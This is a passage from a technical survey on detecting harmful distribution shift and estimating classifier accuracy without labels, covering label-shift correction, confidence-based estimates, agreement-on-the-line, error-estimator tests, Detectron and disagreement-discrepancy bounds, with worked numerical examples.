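| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
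| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods pulled the estimates towards the middle, and the confusion-matrix method did so more strongly. This is probably because the researchers estimated the matrix on the training cases, where the network looked more accurate than it was. Using held-out cases would avoid that bias, so the comparison puts the confusion-matrix method at an avoidable disadvantage. Expectation-maximization has a different weakness, since it relies on the model's probabilities being close to correct on the source data.

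### What the wrong assumption costs

Return to the model with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8. Suppose the share of positive cases stays at 10%, but a new scanner adds noise that makes healthy patients look ill, and specificity falls to 0.49. The inputs within the negative class have moved, so this is not label shift. The label-shift formula can still produce an answer:

| | True positive share | True specificity | Positive predictions | Accuracy by the formula | True accuracy |
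|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% | 0.80 | 27% | 81% | 81% |
| Label shift | 50% | 0.80 | 55% | 85% | 85% |
| Noisy scanner | 10% | 0.49 | 55% | 85% | 53% |

The formula's inputs are the same in the last two rows, so it gives the same estimate. The monitor would report that the error had fallen by four points when it had risen by 28. More data would reduce the uncertainty around the wrong figure without correcting it.

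Assuming covariate shift when label shift has occurred can also lead to the wrong verdict. In the two-class example with centres at ±1, the share of class 1 falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and the error rises from 13.9% to 22.1%. Reweighting the source data with the exact density ratio gives an estimate of only 17.3%. The weights correctly make inputs on the left more common, but the estimate still uses the source's label probabilities at each input, which are now too high for class 1. With a tolerance of five points, the monitor would classify this harmful shift as benign.

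The same mistake affects methods that use weights to adjust prediction sets. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) simulated a pure label shift with ten classes and sets designed to contain the true label 90% of the time. Coverage for the worst class fell to 82.8% with weighting by the ratio of input densities, but was 89.1% when each class was calibrated separately on unweighted source data, as the label shift assumption permits.

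### Checks that can refute an assumption, and checks that cannot

The label shift assumption limits how the inputs can be distributed, so unlabelled data can show that it is false. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting each labelled source case by the estimated ratio P_T(y) / P_S(y), then comparing the weighted source inputs with the target inputs using a kernel distance such as MMD. If the remaining difference is too large to be chance, a change in class shares alone cannot explain the target data. The threshold for this test must allow for error in the estimated weights.

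The comparison must use something other than the predictions that produced the estimate. In the scanner example, the reweighted source data contain exactly 55% positive predictions because the formula sets the share so that they match. Comparing the level of noise in the images would reveal the problem. If only 15% of predictions were positive, the estimated share would be −7%, which is impossible. With a large sample, this would also show that either the assumption or the measured error rates are wrong.

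Covariate shift is harder to refute, because any distribution of inputs is compatible with an unchanged P(y|x). A team should check whether the weighted source inputs resemble the target inputs, but this tests only the weights. Passing the label-shift check doesn't prove label shift either. In the example with centres at ±1, the target inputs perfectly fit both a pure label shift, under which the error would be 22.1%, and a pure covariate shift, under which it would be 17.3%, so no test on the inputs can distinguish the two.

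A few true labels can show that an accuracy estimate of 85% is wrong. If accuracy were really 85%, the chance of eight or more mistakes in 20 randomly chosen cases would be about 0.6%. With the noisy scanner, the chance is about 80%.

### When the assumption holds only roughly

Real data seldom meet either assumption exactly. For covariate shift with two classes and the 0–1 loss, if the probability of class 1 has changed by at most two percentage points at every input, the estimated error is off by at most two percentage points, apart from errors in the weights and chance variation.

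A small violation of the label shift assumption also leads to a small mistake, but the estimate can move in the wrong direction. If specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.78 and the share of positives stays at 10%, the true error rises from 19.0% to 20.8%. The extra positive predictions raise the formula's estimate of the share of positives, so its estimate of the error falls to 18.7%.

Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, derived guarantees for the maximum-likelihood estimate, which expectation-maximization computes. Suppose a fraction λ₀ of the target cases comes from some arbitrary other distribution, the rest follow label shift exactly, and the model's source probabilities are correct. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

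C × (sum of the absolute errors in the class shares)² ≤ λ₀ + (k log(n/k) + ξ) / n,

where k is the number of classes, n is the number of target cases, and C is a constant that is smaller when the classes are harder to tell apart. The nature of the contaminating cases doesn't matter, only how many there are. But the square on the left makes the guarantee weak. Contamination of 1% allows a total error of 0.1/√C, and collecting more data won't reduce it. With two classes and 10,000 cases, k log(n/k)/n is about 0.0017, so contamination starts to dominate the bound at around 17 cases in 10,000.

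These are upper limits, and the typical error may be much smaller. They also cover only the class shares among the uncontaminated cases, so the model could still be wrong about every contaminating case. If the model's probabilities are inaccurate, another of Lecestre's bounds multiplies that inaccuracy by the largest ratio of target share to source share. When a disease becomes ten times as common, the same inaccuracy counts ten times as much in the bound.

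Newer estimators mainly reduce chance error. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (Chow, 2022) proves that its method has the lowest large-sample variance in a family that includes nearly all existing methods. In its experiments, the gain was largest when target cases far outnumbered source cases, which is common in monitoring. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports consistently better estimates than expectation-maximization on MNIST and CIFAR-10, across different levels of model calibration and sizes of label shift. Both methods still assume that P(x|y) is unchanged, so their lower variance would not correct the 85% accuracy estimate for the noisy scanner.

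## Estimating error without labels from confidence and error models

The formulas in the last section require one part of the joint distribution to stay the same. Other methods instead make assumptions about how models behave. Some assume that a model's confidence still indicates how often it is right, others that several models lose accuracy in a regular pattern, and others that a second model can still identify the cases the first gets wrong. These methods don't require estimating a density ratio or class shares, but each fails when its assumption does not hold on the new data.

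### Three estimates from confidence

A classifier's confidence in a prediction, conf(x), is the highest probability it gives to any class. If the model is calibrated on the target, its accuracy there equals its average confidence, so the simplest estimate is

estimated target accuracy = AC_T, the average of conf(x) over the target batch.

Neural networks are often overconfident even on source data. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, therefore use only the change in average confidence, which they call the difference of confidences, or DoC:

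DoC = AC_S − AC_T, and estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − DoC.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count cases instead of averaging. Their method, average thresholded confidence or ATC, chooses a threshold t on labelled source data so that

share of source cases with conf(x) < t = source error rate,

and then estimates the target error as the share of target cases with conf(x) < t. The cases below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong, since only the totals have to match. Negative entropy, Σ f_k(x) log f_k(x), can replace confidence as the score. It uses the probabilities of all the classes, not just the highest one.

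Suppose a model gets eight of ten held-out source cases right, with these confidences:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.76, 0.70.

The average is 0.90, so the model is overconfident by ten points. Two cases should fall below the ATC threshold, so t can be 0.80. A new batch without labels has these confidences:

0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.78, 0.74, 0.66, 0.61.

Their average is 0.83, so average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 83%. DoC is 0.07, which gives 73%. Four cases fall below 0.80, so ATC gives 60%. Ten cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the methods can also disagree on large batches because they use different features of the same distribution.

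DoC and average confidence give the same estimate if average confidence on the source equals source accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on source data, brings the two estimates closer. In one comparison by Garg and colleagues, on natural shifts from ImageNet, scaling reduced the average error of the accuracy estimates from 18.1 to 6.0 points for average confidence and from 8.1 to 5.8 for DoC.

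### How accurate the estimates were

The table shows more results from Garg and colleagues, all after temperature scaling and with negative entropy as the ATC score. Each figure is the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
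| Satellite images, later years | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

In Living-17 and Nonliving-26, each class combines several ImageNet classes, and the "new kinds" are those ImageNet classes that were absent from training. ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but its average error of 11 or 18 points is too large for deciding whether a model has exceeded a five-point tolerance.

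Guillory and colleagues also used DoC as the input to a regression that predicts the drop in accuracy. They fitted the regression on artificially corrupted images with known labels and tested it on natural shifts. Predictions that assumed no drop were off by 23 points on average. Using average confidence reduced the error to 9.2 points, DoC without regression to 7.2 and DoC with regression to 5.0. Regressions on MMD were no better than average confidence, and those on the output of a domain classifier barely improved on assuming no drop. This fits the earlier finding that the size of a shift is a poor predictor of its harm.

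The regression requires several labelled shifts that resemble the target shift. Garg and colleagues fitted one on shifts among familiar kinds of animal in Living-17 and applied it to new kinds. It reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without regression.

### Confident and wrong

The main objection to all three estimates is that a model can be wrong about unfamiliar inputs without losing confidence. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) shows a deep network confidently misclassifying images of age groups, animal breeds and species that were absent from its training data. Guillory and colleagues found that average confidence was too optimistic under natural shifts. Their hardest test was ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. Accuracy fell by 87 points on average.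 The estimate from average confidence was off by 48 points, and the one from DoC with regression by 39. Fitting the regression on natural shifts instead reduced the DoC estimate's error to 29 points.

Better uncertainty estimates help only partly. In a large comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, cited by Ginsberg and colleagues, ensembles of networks generally did best, but every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as covariate shift increased.

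In the two-class example with centres at ±1, the estimates can move in the wrong direction. With class 1 at its source share of 0.7, the best classifier is 86.1% accurate, and we assume it outputs the exact source probabilities. Now a new kind of case makes up 20% of the target. It belongs to class 0 but lies at x₁ = 3, deep inside the region of class 1, so the classifier assigns it to class 1 with 99.9% confidence. True accuracy falls to 0.8 × 86.1% = 68.9%, while average confidence rises to 88.9%. DoC also estimates 88.9%, and so does ATC, because every new case lies above its threshold. A monitor using any of the three would report that accuracy had risen by nearly three points when it had fallen by 17.

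These methods cannot detect a change in the labels alone. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, changed the outcomes in a set of 1.37 million loans but left the applicants' data as they were. The distributions of scores, features, entropy and confidence did not change in any period. This result follows from the design, but it illustrates that such a change goes undetected even when several of these measures are combined.

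### What confidence assumes about the shift

If the model outputs the exact source probabilities P_S(y|x), its average confidence on the target is the accuracy it would have there if P(y|x) had stayed the same. This is the covariate shift estimate that reweighting gave in the last section, without needing weights, so it is wrong in the same way under label shift. In the two-class example, it again gives an error of 17.3% instead of 22.1%.

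ATC gives about 19% in that case, which is closer to the truth but would be too high if covariate shift had produced the same target inputs. Garg and colleagues prove that no estimator can be right in both cases.

"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" also describes a simple setting in which ATC's error estimate is exact for large samples. Each case has a feature that determines the label and a spurious feature, such as an image's background, that usually agrees with the label. The classifier uses both. It makes mistakes only when the spurious feature is misleading and the evidence from the first feature is too weak to outweigh it. The cases below the ATC threshold all have a misleading spurious feature, and there are as many of them as the classifier gets wrong. If cases with a misleading spurious feature become twice as common, the error rate and the share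 of cases below the threshold both double.

The estimate can also fail when the first feature changes. In the same setting, ATC can overestimate accuracy if the cases with the clearest evidence disappear. The threshold relied on wrong predictions above it being balanced by right ones below it, and this shift removes some of those right ones. A team can rarely tell from confidences alone which of these changes has occurred.

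### A regularity between source and target accuracy

The methods above look at one model at a time. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on source and target data. For many shifts, the models fell close to a straight line after a transformation of both accuracies:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

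Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to change. The slope a and intercept b depend on the shift and are the same across the models. In a later study, they were 0.768 and −0.287 for CIFAR-10.2, a new test set made to resemble CIFAR-10. A model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should therefore have about 84% on CIFAR-10.2, and one with 90% should have about 76%.

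The line fit very closely for several shifts, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) of 0.997 for CIFAR-10.2, 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Nearest-neighbour methods and random forests followed the same lines as neural networks. Changing the training set size or training time moved a model only along the line.

A simple model suggests why such lines arise. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ and a boundary through the origin has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). If a shift multiplies the centres by α and the standard deviation by γ, the expression inside Φ is multiplied by α/γ for every classifier. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5%, and one with 85% falls to 76.6%. Also moving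 the centres in a random direction hardly changes this when there are many dimensions. But the pattern can break if the direction depends on the classifiers, as when an adversary chooses it.

Source and target accuracy did not follow a useful line under other shifts. On Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images, models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, or chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary Gaussian noise, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, which is consistent with the simple model. Models pretrained on other data sometimes followed a different line from models trained from scratch, as ImageNet-pretrained models did on wildlife camera photographs.

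Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with nuisance features can make source and target accuracy negatively correlated. Choosing the model with the best source accuracy would then tend to select one that performs poorly on the target.

### Agreement between models

Fitting the accuracy line directly requires target labels, but Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to fit it without them in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. The agreement between two models is the share of cases on which they make the same prediction. When the accuracies of neural networks lay on a line, the agreements between pairs of networks did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

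In the simpler version, ALine-S, the monitor measures the agreement of every pair of models on source and target data, fits a and b to the transformed agreements, and applies the line to the deployed model's source accuracy. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 94% of source cases and 85% of target cases, and another on 86% and 74%. The line through the transformed points has a slope of about 0.83 and an intercept of about −0.25, so a network with 90% source accuracy should have about 79% accuracy on the target. In practice one would fit the line to many pairs.

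The second version, ALine-D, also uses the agreements of the particular models concerned. For each pair h and h′, it sets

average of Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × [average of Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)],

where the averages are over the two models. The target accuracies are the only unknowns. With at least three models, there are enough equations to find them by least squares.

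The table gives results for ALine-D and ATC, again as average errors in percentage points, with R² for the line through the agreements.

| Target data | R² of agreement | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Breast tissue, new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
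| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Baek and colleagues claim an error of at most two points where agreement lies on a line, but their own results on CIFAR-10.2 are a clear exception. The agreement line fits almost perfectly there, with a slope of 0.839, while the accuracy line's slope is 0.768. A close fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the two lines coincide.

The fit is still useful because a low R², as in the last two rows, shows without any labels that the estimate deserves little trust. But the check can't detect a change in the labels alone. If the inputs have the same distribution as before, every pair agrees as often as before, so the points lie exactly on the line with slope 1 and intercept 0. The method then reports the old accuracy, however many labels have changed. The same problem arises if all the networks make the same mistake on new inputs.

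The method also needs several neural networks, because the slopes did not match for other types of model. Saved versions from one training run can replace separately trained networks, though the estimates are less accurate. Estimates made this way were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

Methods based on confidence and agreement estimate accuracy but don't limit false alarms over time. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to unlabeled data by replacing the true errors with the output of a second model, the error estimator.

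The second model may have an easier task than the first. If a model for house prices does badly only on very old houses, the estimator needs to recognize old houses but doesn't need to know their prices. Even so, its predictions of the size of an error may be poor. The method therefore uses them only to separate large errors from small ones. It has four steps:

1. Divide the labelled source cases kept out of training into two halves. On the first half, train the estimator r̂(x) to predict the loss of the deployed model, E = ℓ(f(x), y).
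2. On the second half, choose a limit q above which a true error counts as large and a threshold q̂ above which the estimator flags a case. Try a grid of pairs, keep those for which fewer than 20% of the flags are false, and pick the pair that catches the largest share of the large errors.
3. In use, flag every case with r̂(x) > q̂. Subtract the source share of false flags from the share of cases flagged so far, and subtract margins for chance in both. The result, L_t, is a lower bound on the share of large errors. The margin for the flagged share must come from a confidence sequence that allows drift.
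4. Raise the alarm when L_t exceeds an upper bound on the source share of large errors by more than the tolerance.

The reasoning behind step 3 takes three lines. With P_t for the average probability over all cases up to time t,

P_t(E > q) ≥ P_t(flagged and E > q)
= P_t(flagged) − P_t(flagged and E ≤ q)
≥ P_t(flagged) − P_S(flagged and E ≤ q).

The first line holds because some large errors may go unflagged. The last line assumes that the share of all cases falsely flagged in use has been no higher, on average so far, than it was on the source. Under this assumption, the probability of ever giving a false alarm stays below the chosen limit.

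Suppose 20% of source cases have large errors. The estimator correctly flags 12% of source cases and falsely flags another 3%, for a total of 15%. With a tolerance of five points, and ignoring the margins for chance, the alarm sounds when the flagged share exceeds 20% + 5% + 3% = 28%. The flagged share therefore has to nearly double, because the test compares only the large errors the estimator catches with all the large errors on the source.

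Amoukou and colleagues also propose a second, more sensitive test. It replaces the total share of large errors in the source data (20% in the example) with the share that the estimator correctly flags as large errors (12%), so it raises an alarm when the flagged share exceeds 20%. Its guarantee is weaker because a better estimator can trigger a false alarm. If the total share of large errors stays at 20% but the estimator correctly flags 18 percentage points of them instead of 12, the flagged share reaches 21% and the test raises an alarm although the model is no worse. The main experiments used this second test.

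### How well poor error models worked

The researchers first checked whether flags remain reliable after a shift. They trained random forests on four tabular data sets covering house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They removed either one category of a feature or 80% of the cases above or below a feature's median from the training data, then gradually brought the missing cases back in simulated production.

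The estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in errors (R² below 0.3). On the source data, the calibration step kept the share of flags that were false below 20%, as intended. In simulated production, that share was almost always below 25% but occasionally reached 40%. The flags caught between 40% and 90% of large errors, depending on the estimator. An inaccurate estimator can therefore still put most cases in roughly the right order, at least when the shift consists of cases that were underrepresented in the deployed model's training data.

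They then compared the alarms with those of a simpler method that puts the estimated errors directly into the original test for the mean. They checked each method against a version of itself that used true errors. Across the simulated shifts, the method based on flags detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. However, the two methods define harm differently. With true errors, the test for the mean classified 1,218 of the 7,273 simulated shifts as harmful, and the test for large errors classified 2,971.

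To test the methods on natural shifts, the researchers trained a model of income on each state's 2014 census data and applied it to other states over five years. The method based on flags detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected only 1% of harmful shifts. The first test, which has the stronger guarantee, reduced the share of false alarms to 0.4% but had much less power, and it detected none of the harmful shifts in the house-price data.

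Amoukou and colleagues report that their assumption held in only about half of the shifts they tested. Where it failed, the share of cases falsely flagged usually exceeded its source level by less than one percentage point. The assumption can fail even when the fraction of flags that are false stays the same. In the example, 3 of every 15 flags are false. If the estimator flags 30% of cases in use and a fifth of those flags are still false, 6% of all cases receive a false flag instead of 3%. The lower bound is then 27%, which is above the true share of flagged large errors, 24%. Subtracting the excess from the bound restores the guarantee, but measuring the excess requires labels.

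### A shift that breaks the guarantee

The assumption fails badly when new cases look difficult but are easy. As in the example above, suppose the house-price model makes large errors on 80% of houses more than a century old, which are 15% of the source, and the estimator flags all of these houses and no others. An agency then takes on a large estate of nearly identical old houses, which the model prices accurately. They make up 20% of its new cases, and the other 80% are the same mix as before.

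The share of large errors falls from 20% to 16%, so the shift is benign. But the flagged share rises from 15% to 20% + 0.8 × 15% = 32%. Subtracting the 3% of false flags measured on the source gives a supposed lower bound of 29% on the share of large errors, and even the stricter test raises an alarm at a tolerance of five points. The bound is wrong because 22.4% of cases now receive a false flag. More data would make the false alarm more certain, since it would narrow the margins around the wrong value.

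A harmful shift can also go undetected even when the assumption holds, because the assumption protects only against false alarms. If a new tax lowers the prices of modern houses and the model doesn't account for it, the model will make large errors on houses that the estimator never flags. The flagged share stays at 15%, so the shift doesn't trigger an alarm.

### Outlier scores and adverse shifts

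An error estimator needs labelled source cases for training. Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, proposed a test that can instead use an outlier score, which is higher for more unusual or more worrying cases. The score can come from an outlier detector that uses only the inputs or from a measure of the deployed model's uncertainty.

The null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantially worse than the reference sample. The test statistic is a weighted area under the ROC curve. The unweighted area is the probability that a random new case has a higher score than a random reference case, which is ½ if the two distributions are equal. The weights emphasize the highest scores, so the test responds more to a growing share of outliers than to changes among ordinary cases.

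Unlike an ordinary two-sample test, Kamulete's test flags a shift only when the new cases tend to have higher scores. In the earlier example, where two clusters of inputs moved apart and the error fell, a two-sample test on the inputs would detect a large shift. With the model's uncertainty as the score, Kamulete's test would not flag this shift, because the new cases have lower scores.

The test controls false alarms about the scores, but an alarm is evidence of harm only to the extent that the scores track the loss. In the earlier turntable experiment, for example, an outlier detector trained on the near side of the objects might give the far side high scores and report an adverse shift, even though the classifier was just as accurate there. Conversely, a score based on uncertainty would miss mistakes that the classifier makes with confidence.

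### The suitability filter

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of whether a model is accurate enough to use on new data. The null hypothesis is that the model's accuracy on the new data is lower than on labelled test data by more than a chosen margin. The filter declares the model suitable only if the test rejects this hypothesis.

The filter starts with signals from the model's outputs, such as confidence and entropy. A second model, trained on labelled source cases, uses these signals to estimate the probability that each prediction is correct. The filter then compares the average probability on the test data with the average on the new data.

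Suppose the averages are 0.90 and 0.88, the margin is five points and the standard deviation in each sample is 0.2. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points. The estimated drop is two points, and its upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3.5 points, which is within the margin, so the filter classifies the model as suitable. With the same averages but only 50 cases in each sample, the upper limit is about 8.6 points, which exceeds the margin, so the filter does not classify the model as suitable.

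The result depends on the correctness probabilities being calibrated on both the source and the new data, or at least being wrong by the same amount on both. If they overestimate accuracy by 10 points on the new data alone, the true drop in the example is 12 points, yet with 1,000 cases the filter still classifies the model as suitable.

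## Testing for harm by training models to disagree

The agreement methods in the last section compare models trained independently. Another approach trains a second model to agree with the deployed one on source data and disagree with it on new inputs. If this succeeds, two models that do about equally well on the source data give different answers on the new inputs, so the source data do not determine the right answers there. If it fails, probably no model of the same type could fit the source data and give different answers on the new inputs.

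Suppose each input is a single number. Source inputs lie either between 0 and 0.4, with label 0, or between 0.6 and 1, with label 1. The deployed model predicts 1 above a cutoff of 0.5, but any cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 fits the source data perfectly. If the new inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.6, the deployed model predicts 1 for all of them, while a model with a cutoff of 0.6 predicts 0. If they lie between 0.7 and 0.9, every cutoff that fits the source data gives the same predictions as the deployed model, although a two-sample test would detect a shift. The same is true of new inputs near 2, far outside the source data.

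The result depends on the type of model. A rule that predicts 1 only between 0.5 and 1.5 also fits the source data, and it disagrees with the deployed model at 2.

### Detectron

Ginsberg and colleagues turned this idea into a test called Detectron. It builds on Rejectron, a 2020 algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues for two-class problems, which makes no prediction where such contradictions occur.

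With two classes, training a model g to contradict the deployed model f only requires flipping f's predicted labels. With N classes there are several ways to disagree, so Detectron uses a loss called the disagreement cross-entropy:

ℓ_dis(x) = −(1/(N − 1)) × Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except f(x),

where g_c(x) is the probability that g gives to class c. The loss is lowest when g gives no probability to f's class and divides it evenly among the others. With ten classes, the minimum is ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and any prediction that still favours f's class has a loss above ln 10 ≈ 2.30. A simpler idea would be to maximize the ordinary cross-entropy for f's class. But that quantity has no upper limit, so training could keep improving it by pushing a single probability ever closer to zero.

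The full training loss combines the two aims:

Σ ℓ(g(x), y) over the source cases + λ × Σ ℓ_dis(x) over the new inputs, with λ = 1/(|Q| + 1),

where ℓ is the ordinary cross-entropy and |Q| is the number of new inputs. A counting argument motivates the weight λ. Suppose g earns one point for each source case it gets right and λ points for each new input on which it contradicts f. With 20 new inputs, contradicting all of them earns 20/21 of a point, which is less than the value of one source case. Fitting the source data therefore always comes first. Rejectron achieved the same priority by copying the training set as many times as it had cases, which would turn 50,000 cases into 2.5 billion.

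The argument counts right and wrong answers, whereas the actual losses change continuously, so g can still lose some accuracy on the source. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training if accuracy on held-out source cases falls by more than five points. The test has four steps:

1. Copy the deployed model and train the copy briefly with the combined loss.
2. Set aside the new inputs on which the copy contradicts the deployed model, and train another copy against the rest. Continue until there are five copies or no inputs are left.
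3. Compute φ, the share of new inputs on which at least one copy contradicts the deployed model.
4. Compare φ with its values in 100 calibration runs, which apply the same procedure to random samples of held-out source inputs of the same size. Raise an alarm if φ is above the 95th percentile of these values.

The calibration runs are needed because a flexible model can learn to contradict f on source inputs too. If the copies typically contradict f on four of 20 source inputs, and on more than seven in only 5% of runs, eight contradictions in a new batch of 20 would set off the alarm.

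Detectron counts contradictions on the same inputs it trained on. Splitting the batch evenly between training and counting would show how well the disagreement generalizes, but a batch of 20 would leave only ten inputs for each. The same training procedure must run on both source and new inputs, since φ depends heavily on how long training lasts. A large network trained for too long disagrees on every input, shifted or not, and the test loses all its power.

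A second version of the test averages the class probabilities of the deployed model and the copies for each input, then computes the entropy of this average. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the entropies of new inputs with those of source inputs. As before, calibration runs set the threshold. This version can detect a change in the probabilities even if few predicted classes change.

For models that don't learn by gradient descent, such as random forests, Detectron adds N − 1 copies of each new input to the training data, one for each label other than the one f predicts, and gives each copy a weight of 1/(N − 1).

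### How few inputs Detectron needed

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, from some hospitals to another in the Camelyon17 tissue images, and between hospitals in a data set of 920 heart disease patients. The table shows the power, in percent, at a 5% false alarm rate with 10, 20 and 50 new inputs.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
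|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37, 54, 83 | 97, 100, 96 | 24, 57, 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35, 56, 92 | 97, 100, 100 | 45, 88, 100 |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33, 52, 68 | 14, 26, 82 | 13, 32, 64 |
| Domain classifier | 3, 4, 4 | 11, 59, 59 | 15, 51, 98 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24, 10, 5 | 42, 62, 69 | 9, 12, 27 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on outputs | 7, 5, 12 | 16, 38, 87 | 13, 22, 46 |

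The advantage was largest on Camelyon17, where Detectron reached 97% power with ten images and the next-best method reached 42%. On CIFAR-10.1 with 10 or 20 images, Detectron's lead over an ordinary ensemble was only a few points, within the standard error of about five points. On the heart disease data, Detectron and the domain classifier used boosted trees while the other methods used a small neural network, so part of the difference in their results may come from the type of model.

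All three shifts were harmful, so the experiments measure how well Detectron detects harmful shifts but not how often it flags benign ones. The 5% false alarm rate applies only when there is no shift at all.

The accompanying theorem is also about shift rather than harm. It considers a model g that contradicts f and counts contradictions on n unseen source inputs and n unseen new inputs. If both samples come from the same distribution, either is equally likely to have more contradictions, and sometimes they tie. The probability that the new sample has more is therefore at most

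½ × (1 − C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. With ten inputs in each sample, this is 41%. A higher probability proves that the input distribution has changed, but does not show that f makes more mistakes.

According to Ginsberg and colleagues, Detectron needs more computation than some other methods, such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the outputs, but about as much as ensembles and MMD with a learned kernel. Calibration takes up to 500 short training runs for each batch size, though a team can do these before deployment. Each new batch then requires up to five more runs and access to the original training data.

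### Disagreement discrepancy and an error bound

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar second model, which they call a critic, to limit the target error. The disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers is

Δ(f, h) = share of target inputs on which f and h disagree − share of source inputs on which they disagree.

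Let y* be the rule that gives the true label of every input, and assume that it is the same for source and target. A model's error is its disagreement with y*, so

R_T(f) = R_S(f) + Δ(f, y*).

Nobody can compute Δ(f, y*) without target labels. But if a critic h has a discrepancy at least as large as that of the true rule, then R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + Δ(f, h). Adding a margin for chance gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

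R_T(f) ≤ R̂_S(f) + Δ̂(f, h) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)),

where the hats mark estimates from n_S source and n_T target cases that played no part in training the critic.

Suppose the source error is 8%, and the critic's predictions differ from the model's on 3% of source inputs and 20% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 17 points, so the bound is 25% plus the margin. With 5,000 cases in each sample and δ = 0.01, the margin is 4.8 points, so the bound is about 30%. With 68 target cases, as in some of the experiments, the margin would be about 19 points.

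This bound improves on the domain adaptation bound discussed earlier, which allows for the worst disagreement between any two classifiers in H. Here one of the two is always the deployed model. The assumption about the critic also replaces the unknown term λ. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from chance error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The argument for it is that the true rule is reasonably simple and nobody chose it to make the deployed model fail, whereas the critic is trained to maximize the discrepancy.

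Finding a good critic requires a suitable loss. Rosenfeld and Garg criticize two earlier losses for multiclass disagreement, because a classifier can make them arbitrarily small while still agreeing with f on most inputs. Their replacement is

log₂(1 + exp(score of f's class − average score of the other classes)),

where the scores are the critic's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. The loss is at least 1 whenever the critic chooses f's class, so a low average loss guarantees disagreement on most inputs. It is also convex in the scores, which makes it easier to minimize, and in their experiments it found larger discrepancies than the earlier losses.

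The researchers tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks. Their critics were linear classifiers that used either the deployed network's internal features or only its raw class scores. The table compares the bound with the confidence-based estimates from the previous section. An estimate "covers" a shift if it is at least as high as the true error. Domain-adversarial training, in the last column, trains a network to produce features that look the same on source and target data.

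| Method | Average distance from true error | Shifts covered | Shifts covered, domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 2% |
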